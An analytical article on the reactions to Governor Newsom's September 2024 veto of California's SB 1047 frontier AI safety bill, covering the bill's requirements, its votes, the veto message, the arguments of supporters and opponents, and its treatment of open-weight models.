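# How supporters, opponents and commentators interpreted Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047

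## What was SB 1047, and what did Newsom do on 29 September 2024?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the most expensive artificial intelligence models. The state legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, his signed letter to the State Senate explaining the veto, Newsom (2024) still agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

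People drew incompatible conclusions from that letter. Supporters of the bill saw the veto as a defeat for public oversight of powerful companies, while many investors and software developers saw it as a victory for innovation and openly published models. Some commentators doubted that the letter gave Newsom's real reasons (the pretext reading), and others thought he had only postponed regulation until someone wrote a different bill (the deferral reading). Exactly a year later, he signed another frontier AI law, SB 53, which the California Governor's Office (2025) described as building on a report he had called for.

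### What the bill would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. He had proposed the idea in September 2023 in an outline bill, SB 294, and introduced the full version on 7 February 2024. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, his office listed Senators Roth, Rubio and Stern as coauthors and three advocacy groups as sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. In the California legislature, a "sponsor" is usually an outside organisation that helps develop a bill and campaigns for it.

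The bill concerned frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the most capable level of their time, which developers usually train with very large amounts of computation. A "covered model" was, in general, one that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and cost more than $100 million to train. If a company spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further to adapt it to a new purpose, the result would have counted as the company's own covered model. As Engadget noted in *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, the rules would have applied to any company that did business in California and met the other conditions, wherever it was based.

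The harms that the bill targeted were extreme ones, and it called them "critical harms":

- the creation or use of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that cause mass casualties
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage
- crimes that an AI system commits with little human direction, at the same scale of harm
- other harms of comparable severity

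Before training a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test the model and manage the risk of critical harm. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that companies would have had to publish these protocols. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) that they would also have had to submit their plans to the state attorney general. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm and produce a statement of compliance with a risk assessment.

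The bill's paperwork requirements rested on a legal standard, "reasonable care". Under this ordinary negligence test from tort law, the law of civil wrongs, a developer must take the precautions that a sensible person in its position would take. An earlier draft had required "reasonable assurance", which critics thought nobody could give. Some of them still found the softer wording too burdensome. Supporters answered that it did not require certainty, and that developers already owed reasonable care under existing law.

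The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Digital Trends, in *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*, quoted the requirement that a developer have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began to train a covered model. The Los Angeles Times specified that the duty applied to models that developers directly controlled, and that the attorney general could have held developers liable if such models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. The limit to models under direct control mattered for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify them, and cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Developers' responsibility for derivative models, the copies and modified versions that others make, was one of the issues that most troubled open-source advocates.

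From 1 January 2026, SB 1047 would have required each developer of a covered model to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. It would have given whistleblower protection to employees of frontier laboratories who reported safety problems. It would also have imposed duties on companies that rented out the computing power for very large training runs. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have supervised how the state's Government Operations Agency applied the law.

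Besides its restrictions, the bill proposed CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster associated with the University of California that would have given startups, researchers and community groups cheap access to the hardware that AI work needs.

### The votes and the two camps

SB 1047 first passed the Senate on 21 May 2024 by 32 votes to 1. On 15 August, after comments from industry, Wiener amended it substantially. He dropped a planned state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and removed the penalty of perjury for false statements to the state.

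The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). Another 13 members who had answered the roll that morning cast no recorded vote on the bill. The Senate approved the Assembly's changes the next day. Secondary accounts with the correct Assembly count give the Senate vote as 30–9, while those that report 49–15 for the Assembly give it as 29–9. On either count, the bill had a comfortable majority in both houses.

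Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped lay the foundations of modern AI, supported the bill, as did the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women wrote to Newsom in favour of it, and more than 120 Hollywood figures signed a statement of support. Equally well-known researchers opposed it, including Andrew Ng, Stanford's Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. Several California Democrats in Congress also opposed it, including Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna.

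AI companies disagreed about the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic, which had asked for changes and got some of them, told Newsom in August that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, publicly backed the bill.

Newsom had until 30 September to decide, as Economic Security California Action noted in *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024). He gave his clearest hint on 17 September, twelve days before he vetoed the bill, in an on-stage conversation with Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, at Dreamforce, the software company's annual conference. He singled out SB 1047 as a bill of "outsized" prominence and said he worried about the "chilling effect" it might have, especially on open source, where developers might hold back from publishing or building on open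 models for fear of the legal consequences.

### What the veto message said

Newsom opened the letter with a short description of the bill, then wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The figure seems to come from a Forbes list. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a joint statement by the bill's three sponsors, attributes the same number to Forbes. Newsom credited the state's lead to its universities, workforce and intellectual freedom, and added that he took the responsibility to regulate seriously. The legislature had sent him several "thoughtful proposals" that year on existing risks, such as deepfakes, misinformation, threats to online privacy and disruption at work.

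Newsom framed the key question as whether the threshold for regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model, or whether the state should evaluate a system's actual risks whatever its size. He argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by looking only at the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might turn out to be as dangerous or more so. He also warned that the bill might curtail innovation that served the public good.

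Newsom's next objection was that SB 1047 took no account of whether a system operates in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. He wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. Much of the later argument about the veto involved this distinction between regulating models and regulating their uses. Model-based regulation, such as SB 1047, places duties on a model's developer because of what the model is or what it cost to train. Use-based regulation covers particular applications, such as screening job applicants or deciding insurance claims, and places duties on whoever deploys AI for them. Commentators immediately discussed whether this objection was consistent with the one about small models.

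About halfway through the letter, Newsom changed direction and agreed with Wiener that the state could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe. He called for safety protocols, proactive guardrails, and severe, clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. But he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, but in context it seems to mean studying what AI systems can do now and how fast their abilities are growing, then using the findings to shape the rules.

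He also disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and with people who thought California had no role in regulating AI's possible effects on national security. He wrote that a California-only law "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, but that it had to be based on evidence and science. He cited, as examples of evidence-based work, the guidance on national security risks that the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, was preparing, and the risk analyses of California's critical infrastructure that his executive order of September 2023 had started. He linked these efforts to the "over a dozen" bills on specific, known AI risks that he had signed in the previous 30 days.

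Newsom closed the letter by committing to work with the legislature, federal partners, technology experts, ethicists and academics on "the appropriate path forward, including legislation and regulation". He gave no date, and he did not name an amendment that would have won his signature or a threshold he would have preferred to the one in the bill. The letter does not mention open source, which he had worried about at Dreamforce twelve days earlier.

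### What he announced the same day

A press release went out with the veto. The California Governor's Office, in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), named three people who would help the state to develop "workable guardrails" for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content:

- Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who had opposed SB 1047
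- Mariano-Florentino "Tino" Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the California Supreme Court
- Jennifer Tour Chayes, who heads UC Berkeley's college of computing and data science

Their assignment echoed the veto message in focusing on a science-based "trajectory analysis" of frontier models and their capabilities and risks. The release was also more definite than the veto message about timing. Newsom would continue to work with the legislature on the matter "during its next session", which meant 2025.

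Newsom also signed a bill on catastrophic risk that day. SB 896, by Senator Bill Dodd, required the state's Office of Emergency Services to analyse threats generative AI might pose to critical infrastructure, including those that could lead to mass casualties. According to the California Governor's Office, the emergency office was already working with frontier model companies on risks to the energy system. Newsom directed it to examine water providers over the coming year and the communications sector soon after. SB 896 put no safety duties on the companies that build frontier models.

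According to the release, Newsom had signed 17 generative AI bills in the past 30 days. News coverage repeated the figure, although the list below it has 18 entries. Most of the bills deal with particular uses or harms, such as deceptive election content, sexually explicit deepfakes, digital replicas of performers, and health insurers' use of AI in deciding which treatments to cover. Two apply to developers. AB 2013 requires them to post information about the data used to train their systems, and SB 942 requires them to offer tools for identifying AI-generated content. As the California Governor's Office summarised them, neither depends on what a model cost to train.

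The legislature had until 30 November to override the veto, but did not. An override required two-thirds of each house, which meant 54 votes in the 80-seat Assembly, six more than SB 1047 had received there in August.

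## Why did Senator Wiener and the bill's supporters call the veto a setback?

Senator Scott Wiener responded to the veto the same afternoon, calling it "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in a statement his office published alongside reactions from the bill's three sponsors. Nearly all the bill's supporters agreed that they had lost something important, but they disagreed about what it was, and some thought they had also gained something from the fight.

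### Wiener's case against the veto

Wiener wrote that AI developers themselves admit the risks are real and growing, and that the large laboratories had made "admirable commitments" to manage them. But voluntary commitments are unenforceable, and in his view they rarely work out well for the public. The best-known ones dated from 2023, when leading AI companies agreed with the White House on safeguards such as testing their models and sharing information about them. Supporters said SB 1047 would have made similar requirements mandatory, according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*.

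Others relied on this argument even more heavily. Aguirre (2024), in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, wrote that the bill "simply aimed" to hold the largest companies to what they had already promised. He heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an editorial in a newsletter on AI policy, made the same case. Both understate how much the bill would have added, because an annual outside audit, a shutdown capability and legal liability go well beyond a promise to test models and share information. Aguirre also thought the only reasonable explanation for the companies' lobbying was that they wanted to be accountable to no one. Yet a company could be willing to test its own models and still object to liability for what other people did with them.

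Wiener also objected to the timing of the governor's criticisms, writing that he would have welcomed them "when there was time to make changes to the bill". He told the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED that Newsom's office had not engaged with his while the bill moved through the legislature. In KQED's *California Blinks*, he said he had met some of the bill's fiercest opponents in person, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, several Stanford professors and the large technology companies, and had made significant changes in response to constructive criticism.

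KQED carried no reply from the governor's office, so Wiener is the only source for this claim, but the public record is consistent with it. Newsom made his remark about a "chilling effect" on 17 September, nearly three weeks after the final vote, when he could no longer ask for changes to the text. Legislators can amend a size threshold, so the same objection in June might have produced a different bill, though it is unclear whether Newsom would have signed it.

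Wiener was angriest about the suggestion that the bill lacked evidence. He said that some of "the leading AI minds on the planet" had helped to write it, and that any implication that it had no empirical basis was "patently absurd". This is one of his weaker arguments, because equally distinguished researchers opposed the bill and a list of eminent supporters does not show what the evidence was. He gave KQED a better answer when he said that people are already trying to shut down electric grids and build chemical weapons, and that the question was whether large AI models would make this easier. But ABC News reported that no model had yet reached the bill's $100 million threshold. Any evidence about covered models therefore had to be extrapolated from smaller ones, and Newsom had some reason to ask how good the extrapolation was.

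In the statement, Wiener also took a jab at the veto message for faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He noted that California had led the country on data privacy and on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, and he thought it had now missed the chance to lead again. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, saw the veto as a national loss too. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) reports his view that the bill would have spurred Congress to act and "could have bought us some time".

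### What each co-sponsor thought had been lost

In a joint press release, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world. Each organisation also included its own statement, and the three differ more than one might expect from a joint release.

Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety" because experts had warned that catastrophic threats from AI "may materialize quickly". The size of the gamble depended on when the first covered models would arrive and when California or Congress would pass another law, and nobody knew either date. Some experts told ABC News that developers might cross the cost threshold within a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from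 OpenAI that April over what he saw as its disregard for AI risks, attributed this to the enormous growth in investment. Newsom had promised to work with the legislature in 2025 but had not promised to sign anything.

Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, said the bill's failure demonstrated "the enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry", which she said wanted to keep a hands-off regulatory environment and very high profits. She also pointed to the bill's support among voters and saw a dangerous gap between what the public wanted and what its leaders did. In a longer release, Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), she also cited the loss of CalCompute, the public computing cluster, which neither Calvin nor the third co-sponsor mentioned. Her organisation works on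 economic inequality, so it is concerned with who can afford to build AI as well as whether AI is safe.

Nicole Gill, who runs Accountable Tech, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, called the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies" in the group's *Statement on Gov. Newsom’s Veto of California’s Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2024). She described Americans as the "unconsenting guinea pigs" of an untested industry and said that AI tools were already threatening democracy, civil rights and the environment. SB 1047 would have done little about those threats, because it dealt only with critical harms.

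Sunny Gandhi, speaking for Encode Justice, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy, said he did not want young people to inherit "a world bearing the costs of what gets broken along the way". He gave examples of the catastrophic threats that Calvin mentioned only in general terms: disruption of the financial system, a power grid shutdown and biological weapons. He added that such disasters would make the public trust AI even less, and insisted that safety and innovation were compatible. Aguirre went further and said that an AI disaster "could shutter the industry".

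Gary Marcus, a scientist and entrepreneur who has written a book attacking the technology industry's conduct on AI, thought the bill was worth less than its sponsors did. He told KQED that the amendments had "watered down" the bill and that its value was mainly symbolic. The veto bothered him because he thought it signaled to Silicon Valley companies that they could cause chaos and probably nobody would make them clean it up. If he was right that the bill was mainly symbolic, Calvin's gamble was smaller than it sounded, because the public would have faced much the same risk with or without the bill.

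### Hendrycks and Clark looked ahead

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm co-sponsored the bill. He found the veto disappointing but wrote that he was "not discouraged", in a statement reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. He believed the bill had united a broad bipartisan coalition and had started to move AI safety into the mainstream. He also thought developers now understood better that they "already have to exercise reasonable care" or risk liability.

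Hendrycks also accused many opponents of spreading misinformation and said that some companies' calls for responsible AI were only public relations. Transformer's examples of misinformation included a claim by Y Combinator, the startup incubator, that developers could go to jail for "failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this "categorically false". The claim may have come from the perjury penalty in an earlier draft, which covered only false statements to the state.

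Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took a friendlier tone. He called the final bill imperfect but "a promising first step". In his view, its core was that developers of the most powerful systems should have to produce meaningful safety and security policies, and that someone should be able to check that they followed them. He considered both necessary for a large and thriving AI industry. He also wrote that many people would have to work together to find the right rules for AI, and that it was "welcome news that Governor Newsom shares this view".

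Clark credited Newsom with a view almost anyone could hold, that people should work together on rules. Clark did not claim Newsom had accepted that safety policies should be checked, though Newsom had written that developers must adopt safety protocols, which is half of what Clark called the bill's core. Mowshowitz, who did not believe the governor's stated reasons, thought Clark was being diplomatic and was right to be, given his position. Anthropic had an interest in staying on good terms with a governor who would decide on the next bill, and Clark said the company would look for a consensus in the coming year.

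Olle was much less willing to trust the process Newsom had announced. She thought it "ironic" to ask people who had spoken out against the bill to design guardrails, and she doubted that anything meaningful would come of it. Her criticism was aimed at Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047 and had her own AI startup. Li replied that it would be just as ironic to design safeguards without the experts who were building AI. If startup leaders and academics had a conflict of interest, she said, so did the large companies that had long had the most influence. Wiener did not publicly side with either of them and said he looked forward to engaging with the working group.

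### Endorsements from before the veto

Much of the coverage of the veto quotes the bill's most famous supporters from statements they had written earlier. Wiener's press release quotes Geoffrey Hinton's call for "legislation with real teeth", but Hinton was endorsing the bill and does not mention the veto. Bengio (2024), in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, called the bill a "light touch and measured first step", but he published that on 15 August in reply to criticism from Li. Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Condemns Governor Newsom’s Veto of Critical AI Regulation Bill* (2024) also repeated Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell's earlier description of the bill as "remarkably light-touch". Elon Musk had backed the bill before the veto too, despite having called Wiener an "utter scumbag".

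Before the veto, Hinton and dozens of current and former employees of leading AI companies had also argued in a letter that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm (MPR News, 2024). *California's AI Act Vetoed* counts 37 employees of leading developers among the bill's supporters, while the co-sponsors counted more than 120. The larger figure may include former employees.

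The actors' union SAG-AFTRA stayed out of the debate while the bill was in the legislature, then wrote to Newsom on 9 September. Variety reported that the union had never taken a position on AI risks outside entertainment before. Its lobbyist, Shane Gusman, cited fake pornographic images of union members, a harm that SB 1047 did not address. Jeffrey Bennett, the union's general counsel, gave a reason that fitted the bill better, saying that actors had experienced one of AI's dangers first-hand and that the bill targeted only the very powerful and expensive systems that could cause a "mass critical problem".

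An endorsement from August or early September cannot show how someone interpreted a letter Newsom signed on 29 September, though all these people may well have regretted the veto.

### Did developers really face no binding restrictions?

Wiener's most sweeping claim was that companies building extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". This was too broad if taken literally, because Newsom had just signed two laws that would bind AI developers, AB 2013 on training data and SB 942 on identifying AI-generated content. But in context Wiener was talking about catastrophic risk, and neither law requires a developer to test whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

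Tort law is a more serious problem for the claim. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, pointed out that AI developers must already take reasonable care that their products do not harm others. In their view, the amended bill "would not have imposed a completely new standard" and would mostly have clarified how developers had to meet the existing one. Hendrycks, one of the bill's strongest supporters, had said much the same about the existing duty.

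Kohler and Klaus wrote for Carnegie California, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their commentary does not mention that the endowment's president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, was one of the three advisers Newsom had named on the day of the veto. Carnegie states that it takes no institutional positions on public policy and that the views are the authors' own. The piece is hardly a defence of the governor, since Kohler and Klaus wanted future bills to keep SB 1047's "trust but verify" approach and argued that society could not leave safety entirely to private companies.

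Wiener's claim conflicts less with the tort-law reply than it seems to. Wiener was talking about policymakers, while tort law has been made largely by judges, case by case. More importantly, a negligence claim normally comes after someone has been harmed, and that person has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Until then, each company decides for itself how much testing is enough. Kohler and Klaus called these decisions "private judgment calls anticipating retrospective liability", and they agreed with Wiener that no law required companies to test their models before release.

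SB 1047's requirements on safety protocols, testing and shutdown would have applied before anyone was harmed. That timing matters more for the harms in this bill than for most others, because damages can't help people who have died in a biological attack, and even a rich company might be unable to pay for a disaster on that scale. Survivors who sued would also have to prove that the model had made a real difference to an attacker who might have found the same information elsewhere.

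The annual audit and statement of compliance would also have been new. Under tort law, no outsider routinely checks a developer's precautions, and a court may first examine them years after the company chose them. Critics replied that AI safety was too young a field for compulsory audits, and that the bill would have fixed the field's methods too early and based liability on best practices that did not yet exist. Kohler and Klaus took the objection seriously but thought audits could help such practices develop. That seems right to me as far as courts are concerned, because it is hard to judge whether a developer was careful without some record of what other careful developers do.

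The third addition was enforcement by the state. An injured person can sue for negligence, but SB 1047 would have let California itself act. Kohler and Klaus wrote that companies that refused to test advanced models would have faced costs and injunctive relief, meaning a court order to do something or to stop. Wiener's original bill gave the state more power, but KQED reported that he cut the text that would have let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before any catastrophe. The veto left the state with no power designed for acting on a refusal to test.

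### What supporters thought they had gained

Wiener ended his statement more hopefully. He wrote that the debate had "dramatically advanced the issue of AI safety on the international stage" and had forced the major laboratories to specify what protections they could offer the public. He added that groups with little history in AI policy, including Hollywood, women's organisations and youth activists, had begun to speak out. He later told a reporter that if the bill's failure led to a productive conversation and real policy, "that's a win in the long run".

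The claim about the laboratories is only partly convincing. Anthropic did ask for specific changes to the bill, but Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), two former OpenAI employees, wrote in a letter that August that OpenAI had "instead chosen to fearmonger and offer excuses".

The evidence for the coalition is better. The co-sponsors listed more than 70 academic researchers, several large unions, over 180 artists and a few AI startups among the bill's supporters, and said that over 4,000 people had called the governor's office in September to ask him to sign. These are the campaign's own figures, and calling takes little effort. Still, few state bills about a technical subject win support from actors, ironworkers and Turing Award winners.

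Legislators elsewhere had also noticed the bill. Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works with lawmakers on technology bills, told ABC News that other states would probably copy it or try something similar in their next sessions.

Not every supporter was so confident. *SB 1047 gets vetoed*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, called the veto a bigger setback than the usual failure of a good law, because momentum matters so much in legislatures and there might never be another attempt. A new attempt, SB 53, followed within months, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025), published by Olle's organisation, Economic Security California Action, described the signing as the end of a "multi-year campaign". Olle welcomed the law's transparency and safety standards and was especially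 pleased that it included CalCompute.

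## Why did investors, open-source advocates and technology companies welcome the veto?

Opponents of SB 1047 were sure they had won. *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024), computer scientist Andrew Ng's letter to his readers the week of the veto, begins "We won!" Ng thought that open source had come "closer to taking a major blow than many people realize". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Newsom's decision "sensible", according to VentureBeat. The investor Marc Andreessen said the governor had sided "with California Dynamism, economic growth, and freedom to compute".

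Ng thanked many people, including the rapper MC Hammer, researchers such as LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, and Clément Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face. He began with Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whom he credited with organising much of the opposition among engineers. Scott Alexander, who supported the bill and writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, used Casado as his example of an opponent who was ungracious in victory. Brice (2024) reported in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation* that by December Casado no longer wanted to drive the conversation about AI regulation.

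Meta was the most direct of the large companies. In a statement that appears in The Verge's *California governor vetoes major AI safety bill*, it claimed that the bill would have "stifled AI innovation, hurt business growth and job creation" and broken with California's tradition of fostering open-source development. Google thanked Newsom for helping the state to lead in "building responsible AI tools" and did not mention the bill. In Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), OpenAI said it looked forward to working with state lawmakers on "deepfakes, child safety, and AI literacy". None of those is a catastrophic risk, so OpenAI was in effect suggesting that California should legislate about something else.

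Investors, open-source advocates and technology companies welcomed the veto because they thought it had prevented a law based on speculative risks, spared open models from the bill's requirements, and protected innovation and jobs. Someone could accept one of these reasons and reject the others, and the evidence for them varies widely in quality.

### Were the risks science fiction?

Ng wanted regulation to rest on "science, not science-fiction". He borrowed an argument from Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who had complained that the term "AI safety" now refers to a broad set of speculative risks with little scientific basis. Ng thought SB 1047 would have required "security theater", precautions that cost money and make nobody safer. Democrats on the US House science committee had similarly complained that the bill concentrated on "extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential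 risks" and largely ignored demonstrable risks, as quoted in From the New World, a newsletter whose author belongs to an advocacy group that opposed the bill.

This view has some support. The journalist Timothy Lee noted in Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (2024) that Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, put the chance of an AI catastrophe for humanity at 80 percent. Senator Wiener rarely argued from that fear and talked more often about risks such as hackers using AI. But the final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), partly reflects it. Developers would have had to report "safety incidents", including a model acting on its own without a user's request and the "escape" of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

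Most of the bill, though, was about more ordinary measures, such as testing. If the required tests had shown that a model could not help anyone build a weapon or attack a power grid, the results would have been good evidence for Ng's side. It is odd to call a risk speculative and also oppose tests that would make it less so, unless the tests are worthless, and Ng does not argue this in any detail in his letter. He did support more research on AI risks and more transparency about models, and he recommended a roadmap by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song and her colleagues.

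Ng also presented Newsom as an ally. He quoted the governor's criticism that the bill was not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis", and agreed that regulation should follow evidence. Newsom doubted the evidence behind this bill, but he never called catastrophic risk science fiction. Ng did not mention that Newsom also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe.

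### Why open-weight developers were worried

The worry arose because a company cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The Los Angeles Times reported in August 2024 that Meta's Llama 3, an open model released that April, already had 20 million downloads. Anyone with a copy could fine-tune it to remove the safeguards, and Meta could not stop them.

The final text of SB 1047 dealt with such modifications at several points in the life of a covered model:

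1. Before training began, the developer had to write a safety protocol explaining how its tests would assess the risks of "post-training modifications". The bill defined these broadly, and the definition included "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse".
2. Before release, besides testing the model, the developer had to take reasonable care to put in safeguards that would prevent both the model and its derivatives from causing or "materially enabling" a critical harm.
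3. The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable such a harm.

The shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled, so the developer's responsibility for other people's versions lay mostly in its own decision to publish the model. It did not have to police what others did, but it had to consider in advance what they would probably do, and people will almost certainly remove the safeguards from a popular open model.

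If a disaster followed, the attorney general could have sued. To decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care, the court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The civil penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation, and the court could also have awarded damages.

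A less-discussed clause would have made things harder for open developers in particular by voiding any contract term that shifted liability to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. Companies that publish open models usually attach a licence, but a licence that made each downloader liable for harm would probably not have protected the company from the state.

### A $2 million modification and a $12 million one

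Most short descriptions of the bill, including *Guide to SB 1047* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported it, mention only the $10 million threshold for people who fine-tune a covered model. The legal text had a second condition, that the fine-tuning use at least 3 × 10^25 operations, which changes the outcome for some expensive modifications.

Suppose a company spends $200 million on 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model and then publishes the weights. The model would be a "covered model" under SB 1047 because it exceeds both the $100 million and the 10^26-operation thresholds.

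Someone downloads the model and spends $2 million on fine-tuning to remove its safeguards. At the same price per operation, that buys 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifteenth of what SB 1047 required for a fine-tuner to count as a developer. This person therefore has no duties under the bill, although criminal law and ordinary negligence law still apply. If the altered model then helps a third person make a biological weapon, the state's case under the bill is against the company that published the original. The state would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, for example by never testing how the model behaved without its safeguards.

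Now suppose the modifier spends $12 million. That is above the dollar threshold, but it buys only 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is below the computing threshold of 3 × 10^25. The modifier is still not a developer, and the original company remains responsible under the bill. At this price, reaching the computing threshold would cost $30 million.

The result would change if computing cost a third as much, because $12 million would then buy 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which satisfies both conditions. The modifier would have created a new covered model and would have all the duties of its developer. The first company would still have some responsibility, because its own protocol would have to address the risk that someone would use its model to create another dangerous covered model.

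The drafting was also confusing. Read literally, the clause on fine-tuned derivatives includes only copies whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. That includes the $12 million version in the example but excludes the $2 million version, which is surely the more common case. Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, summarised the clause as applying to fine-tuning that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, which is nearly the opposite. The legislature presumably meant to include cheap modifications, and the original developer would have had to assess the risks of post-training modifications before release whether or not the result counted as a "derivative". But a company's lawyers would have noticed the confusion, and lawyers tend to assume that a court will choose the worse reading.

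### Had the August amendments solved the problem?

Timothy Lee thought that SB 1047 might have worked if it had applied only to proprietary models, because the large laboratories were already taking many of the precautions it required and could easily afford the rest. He argued that open-weight models were different because people can remove any safeguard once the weights are published. If every large model must meet a set of safety rules, he wrote, "you basically can't allow large open-weight models". He conceded that the bill did not ban them outright but thought it "came pretty close", since Meta's lawyers might well have decided that publishing a model above the threshold was too risky. He preferred to regulate finished systems rather than models.

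Others worried more about fairness than about a ban. Lav Varshney, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, told VentureBeat that a model's original developer and whoever fine-tunes it should share responsibility, because people may adapt the model in ways its developer could not have imagined. The newsletter From the New World compared the bill to punishing a carmaker when a customer "mounts a machine gun on their car" and shoots people. It added that someone modifying a model could feed it sensitive or even classified data that the original never contained.

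The car analogy works well if the modifier supplied the dangerous knowledge, because the original company could then have argued that its model did not materially enable the harm. It works badly for the cases that worried the bill's supporters. If the model had already learned how to design a pathogen, and the modifier only removed the instruction not to reveal it, the dangerous knowledge came from the company's own product.

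Supporters replied that Wiener had already dealt with most of these objections. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin explained the changes on behalf of one of the co-sponsors. The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning was now permanent, so no agency could lower it. People who built on a model that others had already fine-tuned would count only their own spending toward it. A developer would be liable only if its model had materially helped an attacker, and not if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

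Wiener had promised some of this earlier. Transformer reported his assurance that developers would not be liable once someone else had significantly fine-tuned their model. After the August changes, he said he had "addressed the core concerns" of Anthropic and many others in the industry, according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*. The final bill also reserved a seat on the Board of Frontier Models for someone from the open-source community.

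The amendments did not persuade Meta. The week before, a company representative had called SB 1047 "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix", and Meta declined to discuss the new version with the Los Angeles Times.

The amendments helped people who modify open models much more than the companies that publish them. A university laboratory or startup that adapted a Llama model for $50,000 could be confident that it had no obligations under the bill. But the original developer remained responsible for modifications below the threshold, and because removing safeguards is cheap, these would have included nearly every worrying one. Wiener's assurance about models that others had "significantly" fine-tuned was true only if "significantly" meant spending tens of millions of dollars, at the prices in the example.

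Calvin's last point also helped less than it seems to. Few attackers could spend $100 million building a comparable model from scratch, so a published model that was better than any other available would often have made a real difference to them. The defence would have been much stronger for a company whose model was no more capable than those already available.

Still, Lee's description of the bill as "pretty close" to a ban is too strong for the models that existed in 2024, none of which had reached the cost threshold, according to press reports at the time. It is also too strong for any later model that could pass the bill's tests. A developer could have removed its model's safeguards, tested whether the model then gave serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and published the weights if it did not. The bill would have come close to a ban only for open models that failed such a test,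 and supporters would say that was its purpose.

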